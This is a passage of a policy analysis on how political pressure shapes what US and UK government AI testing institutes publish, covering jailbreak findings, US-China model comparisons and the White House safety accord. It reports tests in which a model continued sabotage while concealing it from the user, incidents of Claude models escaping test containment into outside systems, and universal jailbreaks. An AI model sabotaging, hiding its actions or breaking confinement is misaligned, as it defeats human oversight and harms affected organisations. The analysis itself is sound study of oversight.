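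Still, a finding against a disfavoured firm seems likely to be fairly safe for a tester, and sometimes useful to officials. Amazon is not a government tester, and it had something to lose because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Yet officials acted on its report within a day, and there is no sign that they held the report against Amazon. If the US institute had brought them the same result, they would probably have been at least as pleased, because it would have given them an official justification for the controls.

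Officials are less likely to welcome the same finding against a firm they favour, but the Grok case suggests that they usually disregard it. Reprisals become more likely if the tester makes the finding impossible to disregard.

No institute could safely plan its work around which companies the government favours, because this changes quickly and officials disagree about it. Trump said in February that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. By April his chief of staff was meeting the company's chief executive. In June the government forced Anthropic's models offline, and by July the two sides had what Bove called "an uneasy truce". Hegseth was openly contemptuous of the company throughout, while Bessent had a reputation for being more reasonable. Lutnick signed the June order, then announced at the end of the month that the government had worked with Anthropic to "approve"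 Fable. A tester who looked for faults in Fable in mid-June to please Lutnick would have annoyed him two weeks later.

### When a finding clears a disfavoured firm

A reassuring result can also be an adverse finding if it contradicts what officials have said about a company. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The old safeguards were in place when the government imposed the controls, so the institute had in effect contradicted the reason for the controls.

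Fall resigned 20 days later. Nobody has linked the two events, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* noted that he also left during an argument inside the administration over Chinese models. The verdict on Fable also became public on the day the government lifted the controls. Lutnick needed a reason to lift them, and the institute's endorsement helped him back down without admitting a mistake.

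Publicly stating that Fable's safeguards were strong would have been much riskier on 13 June, the day after the order. It would have made Lutnick look foolish and given Anthropic excellent evidence for a lawsuit. A favorable test result in the Pentagon dispute could have been even more dangerous. Lin had seen no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model, but the appeals court accepted that the department reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to refuse military work. A government test showing that Claude reliably did everything the contract allowed would have helped Anthropic on this point while the case was still open.

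Clearing a disfavoured firm while the government is still acting against it is probably more dangerous to a testing institute than finding fault with it. A favourable result could undermine the government's legal argument, as the 2025 intelligence assessment on Venezuela did before two intelligence officials lost their jobs. Officials could also dismiss a result favourable to Anthropic as the work of the company's friends, since the White House has already removed Collin Burns over his ties to it. Clearing a disfavoured firm may even be more dangerous than an ordinary finding against a favoured one, which officials can usually ignore.

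The publication halt has also left the institute with little control over how the public learns of such results. People know what its researchers thought of Fable mainly because Anthropic chose to announce it. The Record and CyberScoop reported the tests, but neither quoted the institute. A company can repeat the flattering part of a result and leave out the rest, and the institute may then be blamed for a judgement it would have worded more carefully.

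### Safeguard findings in system cards

The UK institute has reported safeguard failures more often and more openly than any other government body. In spring 2026 it found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the institute often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and that the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model any less capable. OpenAI added that it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

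The US institute gets no credit for such findings in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes a section on the institute's tests of hacking ability, next to one on the UK institute's. Those tests measured what the model could do, which a company has less reason to mind.

The UK institute has suffered no known reprisal for its jailbreaks, partly because companies report them in their own system cards. The company decides how to describe the results and can usually add that it has already fixed the jailbreak, which makes the company look careful. The description also tends to come near the end of a very long technical document, where few politicians will see it.

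The results don't put any one company at much of a disadvantage either. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reported that safeguards were improving but that every system tested remained vulnerable. If all the leading models have the same weakness, no developer can complain that the institute has singled it out. NIST's face recognition study may have escaped punishment for a similar reason. Ministers were also happy to advertise the UK institute's finding, because it showed that Britain had testers good enough to break the world's best models.

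But nearly all of these models come from American companies such as OpenAI, so British ministers have no obvious reason to be angry about the finding. The record shows that companies can tolerate frequent bad news about their safeguards, which weakens the first premise, but it doesn't show what a government would do to a tester who embarrassed a company it cared about. Better evidence would be a damaging result from the institute about a British company that ministers were promoting, or the same jailbreaks published by the US institute.

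### When a company withdraws access

A company can also punish an institute on its own, by refusing to let it test the next model. No frontier firm is known to have cut off either institute because of a finding. The September interruption to British testing began with the White House, not with a company. After describing the UK institute's jailbreaks, OpenAI said it remained committed to working with the testers, including on more tests of the same model.

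After its trouble in June, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to support the tests. The company could hardly refuse, because it was negotiating for the return of its best products. The promise shows that the US government can get access when it wants it, but is weaker evidence of what companies would do if they were free to choose.

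A company that is free to stop working with government testers still has good reasons to continue. The testers find flaws before criminals do, and a company that left straight after a bad result would look as though it had something to hide. But leaving may be getting easier, because there are now other testers. Four private organisations spent over a month trying to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI could report that it had dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK institute's findings were less reassuring. A company that preferred the private testers could drop the institute and still tell customers that outsiders had checked its model.

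Reducing the quality of access would be more discreet. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the UK institute the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policies and live information about which requests its filters had flagged. Without this help, the testers would probably have found fewer jailbreaks or taken longer to find them.

The effect would be greatest on findings about behaviour against the developer's intentions. The institute could read GPT-5.6's full reasoning, but not that of the earlier models it used for comparison. In one test, it placed the model partway through a task where sabotage had already begun. The model continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. Testers who saw only the model's messages to users would have missed most of this. If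 a company withheld the reasoning next time, its system card would list fewer problems, and readers could easily mistake that for an improvement in the model.

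## Findings that a rival country's models have caught up

American politicians often say that the United States leads China in AI, and the US institute is one of the few official bodies that can test that claim. If it reported that a Chinese model had caught up, it would contradict the government. Every comparison the institute has published so far has shown an overall American lead.

### The comparisons up to May 2026

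President Trump's AI Action Plan told the institute to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the first came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute compared three models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model outscored the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. Its lead was widest in hacking and software engineering, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

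The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, its most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An American model of similar ability also cost 35% less to use.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report itself was more cautious. MeriTalk pointed out its disclaimers that the measurements had known limitations and that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other. Lutnick's public claim made it more awkward for the institute to reach a different conclusion later. NIST's announcements of the next few evaluations include no statement from him.

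In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it solved 40% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it beat GPT-5 on one of the two maths tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI also found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. The institute has reportedly stopped publishing tests of this kind.

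On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models. But V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where the institute compared costs. Seven months earlier, American models had held the price advantage. There is no known reprisal for this result.

### How test scores become months

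The eight-month figure comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. The institute treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model's chance of solving a task then depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, both measured in points:

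odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 400 extra points multiply them by ten.

If the leading model solves a certain task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 10, so it succeeds once in 11 attempts, or about 9% of the time. A model 200 points behind has odds of 1 to the square root of ten, or about 1 to 3.16, so it succeeds about 24% of the time.

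In the May report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. V4 Pro should therefore succeed about 24% of the time on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, and only about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

The institute converts points into months by finding an older American model of about the same ability. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The conversion can mislead when progress is uneven, because a gap of only a few months may include a very large jump in ability.

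### How the choice of tests changes the gap

A 400-point gap makes little difference to success rates on easy tasks. If the leader solves a task 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1), a model 400 points behind has odds of 9.9 to 1 and still solves it 91% of the time. Someone who wants two models to look equal can pick tests that both usually pass, and the May report contains some good examples of such tests.

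| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek appears to have almost caught up in the first three rows and to be far behind in the last three. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old.

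The institute defends its estimate by saying that it committed to a list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also used some private tests, so developers are less likely to have trained their models on the answers. This is a good reason to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's. But outsiders can't check a private test, so they have to trust the institute, and they may trust it less if they think politicians control what it publishes. The list of benchmarks has also changed since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the next report in the series, has no results for abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

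The evidence suggests that the American institute tested Chinese models carefully and did not try to make them fail. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check its set-up. For the maths tests on GLM-5.2, it used special instructions from the developer, the Beijing firm Z.ai, without which the model scored 5–10% lower.

A better objection is that the institute tested the American models in the GLM-5.2 report with some of their safeguards turned off. Otherwise they would have refused many of the hacking tasks. This is the right way to compare what models can do, but it exaggerates the lead a criminal would notice. The public gets the American models with their safeguards on, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

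### Three reports during the publication halt

Since the halt began in June 2026, the institute has published three reports on its model tests, all on Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released the first, a report on GLM-5.2, on 17 July and gave its completion date as 8 July.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. The institute judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The summary gives only these release dates, which put the gap at about six months overall and four months in hacking. But in hacking, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced during those four months. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

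Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the day before the GLM-5.2 report came out. The new model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a website-coding test run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* mentioned the institute's eight-month estimate as one of those that had reassured American leaders.

Six days later, the UK and US institutes published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that made Kimi K3 look much weaker. They tested it on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the main ExploitBench result as 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

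The difference was even greater for the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never managed one, while the American models managed 20 out of 41 on average. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

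Kimi K3 could be excellent at building websites and much worse at hacking, so Arena and the institutes may both be right. But the joint report covered only hacking, so it could not settle whether China had caught up in general. The report also based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark, and it averaged the American models together without naming them.

On 17 September, the institute published its third report of the halt, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It concluded that no other open-weight model was as capable at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

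### Political convenience or secrecy

The pattern looks suspicious. Officials stopped the institute from reporting on American models, then allowed three reports that showed Chinese models behind. The Kimi K3 report appeared when the administration needed good news. The UK institute had planned to run its usual tests once Moonshot released the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it. The joint report came out four days before the planned release and included only some of those tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The report was evidently rushed, though perhaps only to warn companies before anyone could download the model.

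Secrecy partly explains the pattern. An institute that tests an unreleased American model needs the developer's cooperation and may learn its trade secrets. The institute did not need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers.

Fear of attackers, the reported reason for the halt, can't be the whole explanation. A report that identifies the best hacking model anyone can download is surely more useful to a criminal than a report on a model he can't get. The GLM-5.2 report also gave the ExploitBench scores of three American models by name, including Mythos Preview. The joint report left out such names six days later, perhaps because officials had tightened the rules or because the newer models were more sensitive.

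The focus on Chinese models also predates the halt. Since the institute was renamed in 2025, every model evaluation in NIST's list of its publications has been of Chinese models, and the other entries are mostly guidance and agreements. The AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. The officials who allowed the three reports may have been following the president's instructions without thinking much about the results.

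The policy is convenient for the government because it publicizes Chinese models' weaknesses and keeps most American models' weaknesses private. There is much less reason to think that officials decide which Chinese reports to release based on the findings. They released the GLM-5.2 report even though it showed a smaller gap than in May, and the GLM-5.3 report even though its main finding was alarming.

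A Chinese model as good as the best American ones would be a real test. The closest candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early December, about six weeks after the announcement, NIST's list did not include an evaluation of it. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared within 36 days of the model's launch. The delay is only slightly longer than usual, and the list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report. If NIST has still not published an evaluation by the spring, it will be reasonable to ask whether somebody stopped it.

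Chris Fall resigned as director three days after the GLM-5.2 report came out. The timing may also raise suspicions, but the search for his successor began before the report was public and probably before it was finished. The report may have made Fall's position worse, but nobody has said so.

### Recent estimates of the gap

The best check on the US institute comes from testers who don't answer to the Commerce Department. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The American testers had also found the two models about equal. GLM-5.2 did worse on longer simulated attacks, where it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not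 tried every way to improve their performance.

Estimates for GLM-5.3 vary more. Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI, an independent research group, put it six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

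Japan's AI Safety Institute also published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

| Source | Chinese model | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months behind |
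| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 months behind |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months behind |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Axios, July | Kimi K3 | Website coding | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Comparable to Mythos Preview, about 4 months older |
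| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Franzen, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Ahead of GPT-6 Astra |

Most estimates of the American lead in hacking fall between four and seven months, whoever made them, so the US institute probably didn't invent or greatly inflate it. The results that show Chinese models ahead come from coding and general tests, and the institute has published nothing on either since the GLM-5.2 report. An official finding that the best Chinese and American models are equally capable would probably come first from those kinds of tests.

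### Who would mind a finding of parity

A public report of parity would embarrass Lutnick, who told the country that American AI dominates. It could also cost American AI companies a lot of money, since Axios pointed out that their enormous valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres depend on their technological edge. The news would be especially awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepare to sell shares. Private evaluators have already declared Chinese models ahead on some tests, but politicians can dismiss a private ranking more easily than a report from their own department.

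A finding that Chinese models have caught up would be especially likely to bring reprisals if it covered general ability, named the American models and appeared soon after a cabinet member had boasted about them. The risk would be greater still if the finding, like the 2025 intelligence assessment on Venezuela, undermined one of the administration's policies, for instance by showing that the policy had helped China catch up.

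But not everyone would object to a finding of parity. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, called Kimi K3's results "concerning" the day after its launch and used them to argue that America was "tying itself in knots" with regulation. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he was criticizing, among other things, a recent push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

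Others used the same model to argue for more government action. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that Kimi K3 had alarmed national security officials. It cited the institute's five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 as evidence that those models have weak safeguards. It also called for the United States to "go on offense" against China's developers, which it accused of smuggling American-designed chips and distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers).

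American companies can also use a strong Chinese rival to their advantage. Anthropic publicly compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, then emphasised that simple tricks got past the Chinese model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy could all cite a finding that a rival country's models have caught up. This gives the institute some protection, because officials who wanted to punish it would be attacking evidence that their own allies found useful. It would also be easier for them to blame distillation, smuggled chips or excessive regulation.

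A finding that America has a large lead can also be inconvenient. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out six days after Sacks warned that America could lose the race, and it made that danger look less urgent, at least in hacking. There is no sign that he objected.

A finding that Chinese models have caught up is still riskier for the institute than any other result about them, mainly because of what Lutnick has said. The most likely response is probably to delay the report or tell the institute to keep it inside the government. Lutnick would then avoid the embarrassment, and other officials could still use the result in private. This would also be easy to arrange, because the institute already needs an exception to the halt whenever it publishes a report on a model.

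### The British equivalent

Britain has much less pride at stake in a race between American and Chinese models. The UK institute reported in July that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, and warned that this left British companies less time to prepare. Ministers gave the institute more money in October.

The nearest British equivalent would be a finding that contradicted a national boast, for example by showing that an AI company ministers were promoting had fallen far behind its foreign competitors, or that a publicly funded British model was no better than a free Chinese one. The institute has published nothing of this kind. Its work concentrates on security, so it would seem strange for it to volunteer a comparison of British and foreign products.

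If the UK institute reported that Chinese models had caught up with American ones, the anger would more likely come from Washington than from London. The White House has already shown that it can interrupt British access to American models. It would also find a British report harder to stop than one from its own institute.

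## Findings that contradict government policy on regulation, political bias or official use of AI

A bad result about a company's model mainly threatens the company, and officials can choose whether to get involved. They have less choice when a result contradicts their own decisions. The Trump administration has decided to let AI companies regulate themselves, to buy only politically neutral AI, and to use AI in its own work, including in war. An institute could produce evidence against any of these decisions.

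### The White House Accord

A finding supports regulation if it gives people reason to think voluntary measures are not enough. In the United States, the most important voluntary measures are now those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during and after training, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee everyone involved.

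None of this is a legal duty, although the accord might one day lead to laws requiring the measures, according to its text. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. When reporters asked him why anyone should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said that, thanks to the president, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

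In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It has since set some deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make failures much easier to see, such as a company not having an auditor on 1 January.

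### A report on missed commitments

Suppose the US institute publishes a report on the six companies in March 2027. Two have no outside auditor. A third has hired one but won't share its own tests for dangerous capabilities. A fourth company's internal team has certified its controls, but its newest model broke out of a closed environment in three of 50 attempts in the institute's tests.

Even if the institute didn't recommend a law, members of Congress who want one would quote its report within hours, because they have had little independent evidence. Most of what they know about such failures comes from the companies. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. The victim in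 OpenAI's best-known case was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that neither company had released the logs. Anthropic had also not told him how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the container meant to confine it. A government tester with access to the models could answer some of these questions even if the companies did not want to.

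### The fight over a federal law

The incidents changed what some lawmakers wanted from legislation. After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, tried to add language to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, on containment, meaning ways to keep a model inside its assigned environment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. But the House was due to be in recess from mid-September until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. After lunch at the White House on the day of the accord, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill.

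That day, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner's request needed unanimous consent, so Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

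Cruz thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, but he is working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader and a Democrat. Josh Hawley, another Republican, wants mandatory testing before release. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate committee talks that Cruz leads. So a finding that companies had missed their commitments would be useful to some Republicans and even some companies.

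A finding that contradicts government policy on regulation would do the most damage in the dispute over state AI laws. Cruz and the administration want federal rules to override what he calls a "patchwork" of state ones. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also tied federal funding to how states regulate AI (summarised in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*). Opponents don't want to give up binding state rules in exchange for weaker federal rules or none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compromise it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

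The administration wants to override state AI laws, which is easiest to defend if companies behave well without them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department. If it reported that a company had ignored its own framework, it would give California evidence for a lawsuit and so help the state enforce the kind of law the administration opposes.

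### Whom Trump would blame

A report on missed commitments would not necessarily make Trump angry with the testers. The companies made their promise to him personally, so he could easily decide that they had let him down. This is most likely if the report criticizes only one company, particularly one he already dislikes. He could then punish that company and keep the accord.

If most of the six had failed, he could not blame a single company. The more natural conclusion would be that self-policing doesn't work, and Trump, Sacks and Johnson have all said in public that it does. When a tester finds weak safeguards at every company, that seems to protect the tester, because no company can complain of unfair treatment. But when the findings are about the accord, a problem shared by every company is probably the most dangerous result for the tester, because it discredits the policy.

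Within a week of the accord, Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). They would share the embarrassment if the government's main response to the security incidents proved empty, so more senior officials now have a reason to mind such a finding.

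### The evidence from Mythos

Alarming results about hacking seem to have moved this same administration towards testing, which is good evidence on the other side. After Anthropic announced Mythos, three more companies agreed to let the institute test their models before release (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)), and Trump signed the June order on early government access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) promised to partner with innovators and "not stifle them", but accepted that more capable AI raised security problems that needed coordinated action. Fortune reported that Google also let the government see a new cybersecurity model before releasing it.

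After officials heard that a model was dangerous, they asked to see more models. This suggests that the administration does not punish all bad news about AI.

The Mythos results did not contradict anything the administration had promised. A model that is very good at hacking is a reason to protect American networks and stay ahead of China, both of which were already government policy. The testing that followed was also voluntary and secret. Officials accepted the alarming results, but they stopped the institute's public reports while putting the June order into effect, and so took control of who else would hear the news.

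The Mythos case should lower estimates of the risk of reprisals for reporting that a model is powerful. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of reporting that the government's chosen remedy has failed, because officials would have no obvious use for that result.

### What the institute could find out

The US institute may never be able to write the report imagined here. It tests models and has no known role in the accord, whose auditors the companies will hire themselves. If a company quietly broke up its safety team, the institute might learn of it from a newspaper. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times story that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. This came soon after the company announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities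 in one of them. A tester who only has access to the model can't tell whether a change like that breaks a commitment, since another team can take over the work.

The promise that models won't hack other systems is different because the institute can test it directly. Such a test would look like ordinary technical work until someone compared the result with the accord. The institute would probably be safer reporting only the result and leaving that comparison to Congress, though almost all officials would still see the connection.

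### The same finding in Britain

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the UK institute still has no statutory powers.

A comparable British finding might be that several companies had broken the safety commitments they signed at the May 2024 Seoul AI summit, which Britain co-hosted. This would embarrass ministers because they have delayed legislation. But they never claimed that voluntary promises would be enough permanently, and they have described the institute's job as building evidence for government decisions, so punishing it for doing that would be awkward. The finding could help a prime minister who wanted a law, though one who had given up on legislation might ask the institute to keep it private.

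The US government might react more strongly than the British government. Most of the companies are American, and the Commerce Department has told its institute to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A British government report that supported such regulation would give the White House a motive, which it apparently lacked in September, to interrupt the UK institute's access to models again.

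### The order against "woke AI"

A test finds political bias when it shows that a model treats one political side better than another. On 23 July 2025, Trump made such bias an issue in US government purchasing by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order covers the language models that federal agencies buy and does not restrict what companies sell to other customers. Agencies may buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and neutral. Truth-seeking means accurate and open about uncertainty. Neutral means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

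The order was out of character for Sacks and his colleagues, whom Fortune (2025) described at the time as champions of speed and minimal regulation. Its text is also less neutral than its rule, since its main example of a forbidden dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order shows that the administration had bias towards such ideas in mind when NIST told the institute's outside partners, in the same year, to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

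A tester could check neutrality with pairs of requests. Suppose the institute asks a model to write a speech for each of 100 Republican proposals and 100 matching Democratic ones. The model refuses to write, or adds warnings to, 19 of the Republican speeches and four of the Democratic ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

It still doesn't settle whether the model is biased, because the two principles can conflict. If more of the Republican speeches relied on a false claim, a truth-seeking model would add more warnings to them. The tester has to decide which differences are justified, and people who dislike the result can attack that decision. A test of whether a model can exploit a software flaw is much harder to attack, because the exploit either works or doesn't.

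### The end of the propaganda tests

The AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, told the institute to research whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The institute's 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking both included such results.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August 2026 to ask what had happened to these tests. His letter cites press reports that the institute had stopped releasing such results in its latest evaluations (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all, and requested an answer by 1 September.

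A reprisal probably doesn't explain the missing results. Evidence that Chinese models spread propaganda suits almost everyone in Washington, and the administration had asked for it. The institute may also have kept testing and only stopped publishing. The reports since the June halt have focused on hacking, so the propaganda tests may have been less urgent.

The results may instead be missing because an official didn't want a government office to keep a test ready that could be adapted to look for the American government's talking points. To measure whether a model repeats a government's talking points, a tester needs a list of them, a set of questions and some other models for comparison. The institute used American models for comparison in its DeepSeek report, and anyone could replace the Chinese list with an American one. No one has reported that an official thought this way, and the general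 halt is enough to explain the missing results.

### If a favoured model is slanted

If the institute used the paired requests on xAI's Grok and found that it consistently leaned Republican, the result would hurt a company the administration favours. It would also suggest that every agency using Grok was breaking the president's order, which would make it much harder to ignore than an ordinary safety problem. The consequences for the testers would probably depend on which way the model leaned and who made it.

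| The model leans | Favoured company | Disfavoured company |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Democrats | Awkward, but the company can promise a fix and officials can take credit for it | Welcome, and a good excuse to cancel contracts |
| Towards Republicans | The most dangerous result for the testers | Confusing, and easy for officials to ignore |

In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and xAI apologised. Within a week, the Pentagon announced its contract with the company. Trump signed his order against "woke AI" nine days after that. This suggests that offensive political output from a favoured company's model, even in public, was not enough to deter officials from doing business with the company, though it doesn't prove that they would protect Grok from a careful government test.

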